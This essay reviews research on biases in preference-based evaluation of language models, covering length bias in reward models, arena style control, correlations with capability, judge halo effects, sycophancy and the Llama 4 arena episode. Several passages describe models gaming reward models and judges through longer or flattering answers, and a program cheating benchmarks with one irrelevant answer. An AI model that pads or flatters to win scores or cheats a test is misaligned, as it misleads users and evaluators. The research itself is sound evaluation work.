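If judges favour long answers, training on their choices may teach a model to write longer ones. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined this in three settings. The first, WebGPT, contains questions with answers that people compared. The second, Stack, contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as better. The third, RLCD, contains conversations for which a model wrote both good and deliberately unhelpful replies. In each setting, the researchers trained a reward model on the pairs of responses, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to score highly with it.

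Answers got longer after training in every setting. On WebGPT, the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). To see how much of the higher reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the rewards within each group. Because answers in a group are about the same length, any improvement within it must come from something other than length.

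On WebGPT and RLCD, the reward rose little among answers of similar length. Singhal and colleagues attribute 70% to 90% of the reward gain in these two settings to longer answers. Their individual results run from 73% to 98%, but the 98% comes from a WebGPT run in which answers grew so much that few from before and after training fell into the same length groups. They therefore repeated the training with a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, which kept the answers shorter. The reward then rose by 0.20 overall but by only 0.03 within groups, so length explained about 85% of the gain. On Stack, length explained a little under half, perhaps because answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

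These percentages describe the reward model's scores, and a preference score could behave differently. So Singhal and colleagues also trained models with a reward that ignored the content completely and was highest when an answer reached a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. As a further comparison, they had the original model write eight answers to each prompt and kept the longest. Simulated judges from *AlpacaFarm* then compared the results with the original model's ordinary answers:

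| Setting | Trained with the reward model | Trained for length only | Longest of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Training for length alone produced nearly the same win rates as training on preferences, so such a win rate is weak evidence that a model has learned what people value. But the last column shows that the judges weren't simply choosing longer answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that this is because the penalty for departing from the original model discourages repetitive text, so the model has to reach its target length by being more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the answers on WebGPT and RLCD became longer and the win rates fell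 to 53% and 51%.

"A Long Way to Go" traces most of the length bias to the reward models. The WebGPT reward model identified the preferred answer in 61.5% of pairs. When its training data was rebalanced so that longer answers no longer won more often, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It had apparently learned little besides length. Another change to the training data halved the correlation between length and reward without reducing accuracy, so reward models need not rely on length this heavily.

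Later experiments show that preference training doesn't always make answers longer. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, trained the chat version of the 8B Llama 3 model on several datasets. Direct preference optimisation on pairs of the model's own answers lengthened its answers by 341 characters and raised its length-controlled win rate by 5.0 points. Using pairs written by other models shortened its answers by 158 characters and still raised the win rate by 2.9 points. These results suggest that preference training can improve a score without adding text.

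Researchers have also built length corrections into training. Some reward models predict length separately from quality, so developers can leave length out of the reward. SimPO, by Meng and colleagues, averages the log probability over an answer's tokens, which keeps the answer's length from dominating its score.

### Style control in the arena

The arena's team introduced a similar correction for human votes in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) opens with the question of why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low when people's experience suggested otherwise.

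Style control adds four features to the Bradley–Terry calculation: the length of each answer in tokens and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The calculation then estimates a weight for each feature together with the models' ratings. The new ratings estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

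Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If each feature has a standard deviation of one, as is usual after such scaling, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes against an equally good model. That advantage equals about 43 rating points, slightly more than the 39 points that separated first place from 22nd in November 2026. The same difference in lists would win the model less than 51% of votes. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight on lists rose to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so much of the apparent preference for lists may be due to length.

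Many models kept their places, but some moved a long way:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Several models share sixth place because their margins of error overlap. Claude 3 Opus gained more from correcting for formatting than from correcting for length, even though formatting has smaller weights than length when both are included. On a separate leaderboard for hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first after correction, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th.

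Style control was at first optional for visitors, but by August 2025 it had evidently become the default. That month, Arena wrote in its changelog that the leaderboard for models that search the web would default to "ordinary Bradley-Terry", because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. This exception makes sense only if other leaderboards already used style control by default. The changelog doesn't list that change, so it probably happened before the changelog began in July 2025. When LMArena relaunched the site in May 2025, it mentioned style control as a feature but didn't call it the default.

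For ordinary chat, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the weights on style features were fairly stable over time in data up to July 2025. The list of features is less settled. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and the answer's emotional tone, rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* from Scale AI, which runs a rival voting site, also describes a form of style control.

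### What the corrections assume

One AlpacaEval prompt asks about the causes of the Great Depression. If one model explains five causes and another explains two, the first answer is longer because it contains more, and a judge might prefer it for that reason. A correction for length would remove some of the credit for the extra causes.

The regression can't distinguish answers that are longer because they cover more from answers that are padded, since the lengths and verdicts could be identical in both cases. In the invented example above, the win rate fell from 60% to 51%. The lower figure is the better estimate of the model's quality if the judge rewarded empty words, but the higher one is better if the longer answers won because they covered more.

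LMSYS acknowledges that an answer's style can be linked to its quality. On a reasoning question, for example, writing out the steps makes an answer longer and also more likely to be right. Cheerful answers may also be better ones. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials, which would help if they changed an answer's length or formatting while keeping its content the same. Dubois and colleagues' experiment varied length by asking for detail, which changes the content too.

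D'Oosterlinck and colleagues raise a different objection. The regression can estimate how a model would do with shorter answers only if the model gives both long and short ones. Statisticians call this condition positivity, and AlpacaEval doesn't check whether a model meets it. If every answer is much longer than the baseline's, the tanh in the length term is close to 1 on every prompt. The length term is then nearly constant, and the regression can't separate its effect from the model's general advantage. The penalty that Dubois and colleagues added to prevent cheating favours attributing the effect to general advantage, so a model that is always long-winded may keep much of the credit for its length.

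D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this happened in one of their runs. After supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, their model wrote 1,883 more characters per answer and gained 7.0 points in length-controlled win rate. Its accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, rose by at most 2.5 points on one version of the test and 5.1 on another. In another run, answers grew by about 10,000 characters and the length-controlled win rate rose by 1.9 points, even though accuracy on the first version was down by at least 6.5 points at every stage of training they tested. They did not test whether a lack of short answers caused these results, but they suggest prompting each model for both longer and shorter answers, which would supply the missing comparisons.

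The arena's version is less exposed to this problem because it estimates a single weight for length from votes on all the models. A model that never gives a short answer still gets a correction, based on how length affected votes on other models. This assumes that extra length has the same effect for every model, but an extra hundred words may be useful from a strong model and filler from a weak one.

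Someone also has to decide what counts as style. LMSYS notes that the same method could treat words typical of refusals as style. A model would then no longer lose rating points for declining to write a scam message, or for declining a harmless request. Whether that makes the leaderboard fairer depends on whether refusing is a matter of style or substance, which can't be determined from the votes.

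If alignment is defined as being preferred, it isn't obvious that the arena should correct for style at all, since any liking visitors have for headings and long explanations is one of their preferences. A style-controlled rating replaces the choices people made with an estimate of what they would have chosen if the answers had the same length and formatting. The correction is easier to defend if the score is meant to measure helpfulness, because an answer can look thorough without being more useful.

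### "It only measures length"

Whole leaderboards measure more than presentation, though critics sometimes conclude that preference scores measure nothing else. Andy Liu (2026), in a blog post analysing 140,000 arena votes, asks whether the arena is "just a style test". On AlpacaEval, Alpaca 7B scored 2.9% even when told to give as much detail as possible, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% even when told to be brief. The raw AlpacaEval ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the arena's, and the same models led the arena with and without style control.

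The criticism is much stronger against a gain of a few points from a new training method. The model has nearly the same knowledge before and after the training, so a change in length can account for most of the gain, as it did for the reward on WebGPT. A raw win rate alone can't rule this out, but a length-controlled win rate and the average length of the answers help show whether it happened. The gain was probably mostly due to length if it disappears under length control, and probably wasn't if it survives and the answers are about as long as before. If the answers have become much longer, even the length-controlled win rate is doubtful.

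A gain unrelated to length may still come from other features of presentation, such as a confident tone. The wrong answer about cake pans could have beaten the right one even if both had been the same length. Neither correction checks whether an answer is true, so *Style Outweighs Substance* compares judges' preferences with more concrete tests.

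## Whether higher scores go with capability, honesty and safety

Two studies from 2024 compared preference scores with other kinds of test and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Much of the conflict comes from the choice of models. The first study compared models of very different sizes and found that preference scores rise with general capability. The second mostly compared versions of one small model and reported that model judges' preferences "do not correlate" with knowledge, instruction-following or safety.

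### Models of very different sizes

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether tests that researchers present as safety tests mostly measure capability. They used 26 open chat models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to a Falcon model with 180 billion, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They gave every model 12 exams, on subjects such as medicine, school maths and everyday physics.
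2. They rescaled the results so that each exam had the same average and the same spread.
3. They calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 12 results that separates the models most. This sum is a model's capability score. It ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.
4. They ranked the models by capability score and by each supposed safety test, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.

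For every test, a higher result means better behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models behaved worse.

| Test | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.787 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.621 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.599 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 0.812 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals), three tests | −0.284 to −0.428 |

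MT-Bench and the arena correlated about as strongly with the computing power used in training, at 0.798 and 0.615 respectively. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its preference score rise and announce progress on alignment without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They conclude that, as goals for developers, alignment metrics are "very similar to other capabilities benchmarks".

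The study gives two figures to compare these correlations with. The maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.815, and the 12 exams in the study correlate with each other at 0.675 on average. The arena's correlation of 0.621 with the capability score is close to that average, but it is fairer to compare it with a typical exam's correlation with the capability score. Two single exams each have their own quirks, which lower the correlation between them, while the capability score averages most quirks out.

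The principal component accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the exam results. The average squared correlation between an exam and the capability score is therefore 0.708, so a typical exam should correlate with the score at about √0.708, or 0.84. The individual correlations in the appendix of *Safetywashing* average 0.83. Eleven of the twelve are between 0.80 and 0.90, and the other, for a test of competition maths, is 0.615.

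Each exam is part of the capability score, which slightly raises its correlation with that score. But GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that isn't part of the score, also correlates with it at 0.777. By this standard MT-Bench looks like another exam, while the arena and AlpacaEval correlate much less with the score. Squaring the arena's correlation of 0.621 gives 0.39, so capability as the exams measure it accounts for about two fifths of the variation in arena ranks. The rest could be conversational skill that exams miss, a preference for long answers, or noise.

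These figures are rough. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.62 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.8, and Ren and colleagues had to leave some models out of the arena comparison. The capability score also gives some odd results, such as ranking the 8B Llama 3 chat model (1.10) above a Qwen model nine times its size (0.76).

A correlation with capability also doesn't show that a test measures capability. Children with bigger feet read better because foot size and reading ability both increase with age. But the charge of safetywashing still holds, because if simply enlarging a model tends to raise its score, a higher score is weak evidence of any work on safety, whatever the score measures. Ren and colleagues also point out that if a safety property improves with capability, larger models will probably acquire it anyway, so safety researchers could spend their time on problems that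 persist.

TruthfulQA is the closest thing to an honesty test in the Zephyr paper, but its scores correlate with capability even more strongly than MT-Bench scores do. If models with high preference scores do well on TruthfulQA, it may just be because they are more capable.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, went the other way, and for MT-Bench the published figures settle the direction. If A and B correlate at r across a set of models, and B and C at s, the correlation between A and C has to lie within

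r × s ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

The correlation between MT-Bench grades and capability (r) is 0.787, and the correlation between capability and resistance to sycophancy (s) is −0.668. The formula then puts the correlation between MT-Bench grades and resistance to sycophancy at −0.53 ± 0.46, a range from −0.98 to −0.07. Among these models, those with higher MT-Bench grades must therefore have tended to be at least slightly more sycophantic. For the arena, the range extends up to 0.17, so the correlation could be positive or negative. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

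### What sways a model judge

The second study, *Style Outweighs Substance*, compares models' overall scores on Arena-Hard with their scores on five separate criteria. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions so that it rated each pair of answers on all five criteria before giving an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the correlations with the overall score were 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

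The researchers conclude that judges favour style and completeness. But each judge gave all six ratings in a single reply, so a judge that favoured one answer overall may have rated it higher on everything. Psychologists call this a halo effect when people do it.

The wording of the instructions makes a halo effect more likely. They define good style as varied vocabulary and creativity, without long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries. Yet the judge ranked one small model above GPT-4 even though the researchers describe its answers as "verbose, didactic, blandly polite". If judges gave such answers high marks for style, they weren't applying the definition and may simply have been repeating their overall verdict.

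An appendix to the study supports the same conclusion. The researchers ran a factor analysis on 12,000 GPT-4o judgments of individual answers, looking for a few hidden quantities that would explain why ratings rise and fall together. The largest factor, which they named "quality", was tied almost equally to completeness (0.84), correctness (0.81) and style (0.81). Safety was almost unrelated to any factor.

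Benjamin Feuer, the study's lead author, returned to the problem a year later in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), which found that most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. When the judge rated one criterion at a time, the numbers changed a great deal but the models stayed in the same order. Feuer and his colleagues take this as a sign that the overlap isn't an artefact of rating everything at once. It is some evidence, but a judge could also bring the same general impression to each separate rating.

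The follow-up also suggests why the 0.999 was nearly perfect. On individual comparisons, all five ratings together explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts, but only about a tenth of the variation in DeepSeek-R1-32B's when it didn't reason first. After Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into an overall rating for each model, as Arena-Hard does, the five ratings explained 99.8% of the variation. Combining hundreds of verdicts removes most of the variation between individual answers. The figure for style therefore describes whole models and doesn't show that a judge decides any single comparison on style.

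Human raters also show a halo effect, meaning that their overall impression of a piece of work influences how they rate its separate traits. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 model judges with people who had scored the same kinds of school essay on several traits. After allowing for each essay's general quality, the model judges' ratings of different traits still correlated with each other at 0.26 on average, about the same as for the human raters with the strongest halo effect. The human figures varied so much with the statistical set-up that the comparison can't show which group has the stronger effect.

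A better way to find out what a judge cares about is to change the answers. The researchers behind *Style Outweighs Substance* took the answers of their best-performing model, altered every one of them in a single respect, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again:

| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text made as concise as possible | 63% |
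| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

These are shares of the original score, so a score of 40 would fall to about 35 if every answer contained a mistake, and to less than 2 if the answers were sarcastic.

In the published example, a user wants to build a chatbot that answers questions from spreadsheets and PDF files. The original answer says to make sure that data from the two sources has a consistent format. The wrong version changes "consistent" to *inconsistent* and leaves the rest of the long answer unchanged. The sarcastic version mocks the user throughout.

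The wrong version changed only one line, while the sarcastic version, written under an instruction to "try to annoy the reader", changed nearly all of them. To compare errors with tone fairly, the researchers would have needed answers with a mistake in every paragraph, or with a single sarcastic remark. Most people would also vote against the sarcastic version. The concise version had lost some useful detail, such as examples of how to process the data, and completeness was one of the judge's criteria.

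Even so, 13% is a small penalty for advice that is the opposite of correct, given that the judge was told to rate correctness. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o-mini missed the errors or noticed them and preferred the answers anyway.

Judges don't reward every display of authority. Two different ways of adding references to a model's answers each lowered its score by almost half, and the judge often called the references unnecessary.

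### Before and after preference optimisation

The same study introduces SOS-Bench, which combines about 152,000 questions from existing tests with known right answers. It groups the tests by the helpful, honest and harmless standard, with instruction-following representing helpfulness, world knowledge representing honesty, and tests of refusals, bias and toxic language representing harmlessness.

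The researchers started with three versions of the 8B Llama 3 base model, each given supervised fine-tuning on a different dataset, and tested them before and after direct preference optimisation. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which Tunstall and colleagues had used for Zephyr.

| Fine-tuning data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
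| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The Arena-Hard score rose by at least half in every case and almost tripled in one. World knowledge scores fell every time, by 1.0 to 1.8 points, which is more than their margin of error of ±0.5 points. The changes in instruction-following scores were well within their margins of error of about 3.5 points.

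Safety rose in all three rows, and the row with the largest gain on Arena-Hard (22.8 points) also had the largest gain in safety (5.0 points). These results hardly support the claim that judges' preferences have no correlation with safety, though three rows can't establish a correlation either. The Magpie model's higher preference score went with greater safety but not with more knowledge.

The researchers also tried four other preference-training methods on the UltraChat model. All four raised the Arena-Hard score, but none improved all three groups. ORPO, which combines fine-tuning and preference training in one step, raised knowledge by 0.4 points but lowered safety by 4.8. The other three methods lowered knowledge. Of these, KTO and RDPO also lowered safety by half a point each, while IPO raised it by 0.6.

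Relying on the smallest of these changes would be unwise. After direct preference optimisation, the UltraChat model's safety score is 46.8 in the table of methods, a fall of 1.1 points, but 48.5 in the main table, a rise of 0.6.

World knowledge is also a weak measure of honesty. The researchers argue that a model can't tell the truth if it doesn't know it, but concede that honesty involves more than knowledge. Their knowledge group includes maths, coding and logic puzzles, so it is another measure of capability. A model that knows less can be more honest if it says when it doesn't know. A model can also know the answer and give the user a different one. The fall of 1.8 points shows that the Magpie model lost a little capability, but SOS-Bench doesn't show whether it became less honest.

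One of the twelve safety tests asks about knowledge useful for making weapons and counts wrong answers as safe, so a model that forgets some science looks safer. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models score worse on this test, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.88. Because it is only one of twelve tests, it probably explains little of the five-point gain.

Arena-Hard was the only benchmark in these experiments with a model judge, and the researchers warned against assuming that judges on other benchmarks have the same biases. They also used only one set of preference pairs for the second stage of training, and expected that a different set could change the results.

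### Why the two studies disagree

Suppose a preference score is the sum of a model's capability and the appeal of its style, and the two are uncorrelated. Across models of all sizes, capability might have a standard deviation of 10 points and style 8. The correlation between capability and the preference score is then 10 / √(10² + 8²), or 0.78, about what Ren and colleagues found for MT-Bench. Fine-tuned versions of one base model have nearly the same knowledge, so among them the standard deviation of capability might be only 1 point, while style varies as much as before. The correlation falls to 1 / √(1² + 8²), or 0.12. If the training that improves style also slightly reduces knowledge, the correlation can turn negative.

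The score works the same way in both cases. The half-billion-parameter Qwen model is far less capable than Mixtral 8x22B, and voters and judges notice the difference. The six Llama models in the table above all score between 21 and 26 on world knowledge, but their Arena-Hard scores range from 4 to 41, so most of that spread must come from something other than knowledge.

The second study also has data on different models, and those results are much closer to the first study's. For eight leading models, the researchers compared preference scores with scores on LiveBench and HELM, two large collections of tests with known answers. Arena scores had a correlation of 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM, while Arena-Hard scores had correlations of 0.51 and 0.40. The researchers call these correlations weak, which is fair compared with the 0.94 between LiveBench and HELM. But the arena's correlations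 are close to the 0.62 that Ren and colleagues found with other models and exams. With only eight models, a measured correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.9.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *TRUEBench* (2025), a test of whether assistants meet the requirements of everyday work tasks, ranked 31 models. Among the models with available results, its ranking correlated at more than 0.9 with GPQA and with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and at 0.74 with the arena. Arena voters favour capable models, but the arena's ranking matches exam-like tests less closely than those tests match each other.

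The charge of safetywashing fits a company that releases a larger model and presents its higher preference score as progress in alignment. It applies poorly to most papers on training methods, because they compare versions of one base model. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, such versions gained in preference score while losing a little capability. The greater risk with these papers is that readers mistake a more appealing style for better alignment.

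### When the wrong answer wins

In the LIMA paper, Zhou and colleagues proposed that alignment mostly teaches a model a style, and used preference votes as evidence. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested that kind of evidence on questions with right answers. They fine-tuned one copy of the 8B Llama 3 base model on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. Then they measured both models' accuracy and had GPT-4o pick the better answer, using the LIMA paper's instructions.

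| Task | Accuracy: general | Accuracy: task-trained | GPT-4o prefers general | GPT-4o prefers task-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Questions that need several steps | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On the maths problems, the judge, GPT-4o, overwhelmingly preferred the general model, which was usually wrong. When both answers were wrong, as they often were, a judge might reasonably choose the friendlier explanation. But the task-trained model was right on 46.5% of the problems and the general model on 14.7%, so on at least 31.8% only the task-trained model was right. The general model failed to win on only 15.6%, so GPT-4o chose a wrong answer over a right one on at least 16% of all the problems.

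The task-trained model had learned to answer in the format of its examples, a chain of small questions and answers followed by a marker and the result. This format probably looked odd next to a chatty explanation, but it would have been more useful to a user who wanted the solution.

On the other task, the judge preferred the more accurate model. A win rate can therefore favour the more accurate model on one kind of question and the less accurate one on another, and readers can't tell which from the win rate alone. Raghavendra and colleagues recommend reporting win rates together with results from tests that have right answers. A judge from 2026 would probably do better on the maths, since recent models are much better at recognising correct answers.

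### Refusals and flattery

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look at particular kinds of answer instead of whole rankings, and their results on refusals suggest that arena votes work against safety. *EvalTree* (2025) used an automatic filter to find arena comparisons in which only one answer was toxic, often because the other model had declined to answer. Visitors preferred the toxic answer in 50.9% of these cases and the non-toxic one in 28.0%, and the rest were ties. With ties counted as half a win, the toxic answers won 61% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 80 rating points on such prompts.

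Such prompts are rare, making up 4.7% of the arena's total by this filter's count. Some visitors may have had no use for the text and only been testing which requests a model would refuse.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) reached the same conclusion by another method, using a neural network to find a small number of describable features, such as informality or refusal, that predict which answers people choose. Across seven preference datasets, the researchers found that arena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When they relabelled the harmful examples in the arena's data, safety improved by 37% with no loss of general performance, so developers could correct this preference and still train on arena votes.

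Other groups choose differently. The same study found that Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while the annotators of two other datasets marked them down. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that, in the human choices it analysed, people were more likely to reject the more toxic answer, and whether an answer was a refusal made little difference. Refusing may therefore hurt a model's score more in the arena than it would with other raters.

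In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied sycophancy by directly comparing accuracy with users' approval. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One was told to put accuracy before agreement and keep to its answer unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Two were told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly, and the fourth had no special instructions. They first gave each version TruthfulQA questions with a simulated user who kept pushing for another answer. The version told to prioritize accuracy was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the one without special instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

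In one experiment, 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In another, 198 people used one to get feedback on emails they had written. The participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

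This is fairly direct evidence that approval and accuracy can diverge in a recent model, with two qualifications. First, the policy questions had no right answers, so the participants weren't marking the model down for being correct. They may have disliked its manner, and a more tactful assistant might be just as accurate without losing approval. Second, each participant saw only one version, whereas an arena visitor sees two answers side by side, and a firm, correct answer can help the visitor notice that a flattering one is wrong.

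Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference in these ratings between the ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones. The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test, compared with 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic version. A developer who wanted higher ratings would have had a reason to avoid the accurate version, but no clear reason to add more flattery.

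Training on preferences seems to make a model more or less sycophantic depending on how the comparisons are biased. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, cites work by Shapira and Benade showing this. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

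## What happens when models are built to raise the score

A preference score that is a fair guide to the quality of existing models can be a poor guide once developers train or choose models to score well. Suppose well-informed models tend to give exact dates and figures, and judges tend to favour answers that include them. As long as nobody trains on the judges' choices, this preference helps judges identify well-informed models. But a model trained on those choices may learn to give exact figures whether or not it knows the right ones, and the judges would still reward them even though they would no longer be a sign of knowledge.

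Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training for a score can still improve the quality it is supposed to measure, along with anything else the judges reward, but developers tend to get more of whatever is easier to change. A few hours of preference training can make a model's answers longer or friendlier, but it adds little knowledge.

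### Training and testing with the same judge

Many papers, including the Zephyr paper, use GPT-4 both to label their training pairs and to judge the results. A rise in win rate could then mean that the model gives better answers or that it has learned GPT-4's particular preferences. Suppose training raises a model's win rate by three points because its answers are better, and by four more because they have a feature that only GPT-4 favors. The win rate would rise by seven points with GPT-4 as the judge, but by only three with a judge that doesn't favor that feature.

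GPT-4's high agreement with people may not hold for models trained on its verdicts. Researchers measured that agreement on answers from models of early 2023, before such training became common. The training moves a model towards the kinds of answer that GPT-4 overrates, where its verdicts are least likely to match people's.

*Preference Leakage*, a 2025 paper by Dawei Li and colleagues, looked for a bias of this kind. The researchers had several large models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, write training answers. They fine-tuned small "student" models on each model's answers, then had the large models compare the students' responses to prompts from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. If one student is better, every judge should prefer it, so a gap between the judges' verdicts is the sign of bias. For example, if GPT-4o gave its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, and Gemini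 gave GPT-4o's student 45%, then 15 points of the win rate would depend on which model was judging.

Judges tended to favour models trained on data they had generated, though the size of this bias varied widely between pairs of models. The bias was weaker when the judge only belonged to the same family as the model that generated the data. It was also weaker after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning, so the usual practice of labelling pairs with GPT-4 may be less risky than training on its answers.

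Switching to an unrelated judge removes only the tastes that the two judges don't share. *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Yuan and colleagues, shows why that matters. The researchers had a 70B Llama 2 model write several answers to each prompt and grade them itself. The best and worst answers became a training pair for direct preference optimisation, and the improved model then repeated the process. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on AlpacaEval:

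| Stage | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on human-written examples | 9.9% | 1,092 |
| After one round on its own grades | 15.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 |

The final model scored higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 15.8%. Its win rate had doubled, and its answers had more than doubled in length. The model graded the training answers and GPT-4 Turbo graded the test, so the researchers hadn't trained on the test judge's verdicts. But both judges may have favored longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo's own win rate rose by 14 points when Dubois and colleagues told it to give more detail, so length could account for much of the final model's 10-point gain. Yuan and colleagues said the link between length and quality needed more study.

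Deliberate cheating can raise scores much further. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that gave the same irrelevant answer to every prompt and reached top scores on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

### Llama 4 in the arena

Developers can also build models for human voters. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), says Maverick has the best performance for its cost and cites the arena rating of 1417 achieved by an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, but it wasn't the one people could download. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers noticed the difference, and that the arena model's label described it as optimised for conversation.

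The arena's team published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. In these, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The team said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The team then added the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

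Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets, but that is a separate accusation from the one about the arena. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, so LeCun's remark applied to more than the arena.

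Style control lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth, still far above the released version, which came 32nd. The correction didn't yet cover emoticons or a cheerful tone, so any advantage from them would have remained. The two versions may also have differed in the substance of their answers. Ranks also exaggerate such gaps, because the score differences between models were often marginal, according to The Decoder.

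Meta presumably had reasons for releasing a different version from the experimental one it advertised. It may not have thought the version that won the most votes was best for general use. If alignment meant being preferred, the experimental version would be the better aligned of the two, and Meta's only fault would be advertising it while releasing the other.

### The best of 27 variants

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the arena in March, just before the Llama 4 release, and that Google had tested ten between January and March. Meta's total was 43 including the separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena, and they disclosed this.

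A developer who tests many variants and releases the highest-rated one benefits from luck. Each rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and the highest of several estimates is probably too high. If 27 variants are equally good and the errors in their ratings follow a normal distribution, the expected highest rating is 2.0 standard errors above their true level.

To put this in rating points, take a variant that wins half of 3,000 votes. The standard error of its win rate is √(0.25/3000), or 0.91 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point is worth about seven rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about 6.3 points. With 1,000 votes it is about 11 points. The expected gain from luck alone is then:

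| Equally good variants tested | In standard errors | After 3,000 votes each | After 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 25 points |

A gain of 13 points corresponds to a win rate of about 52% against an equal model. Users would hardly notice the difference, but it could move a model several places up a crowded leaderboard. The gain grows slowly with the number of variants. At 3,000 votes, going from 27 to 50 variants adds less than two points.

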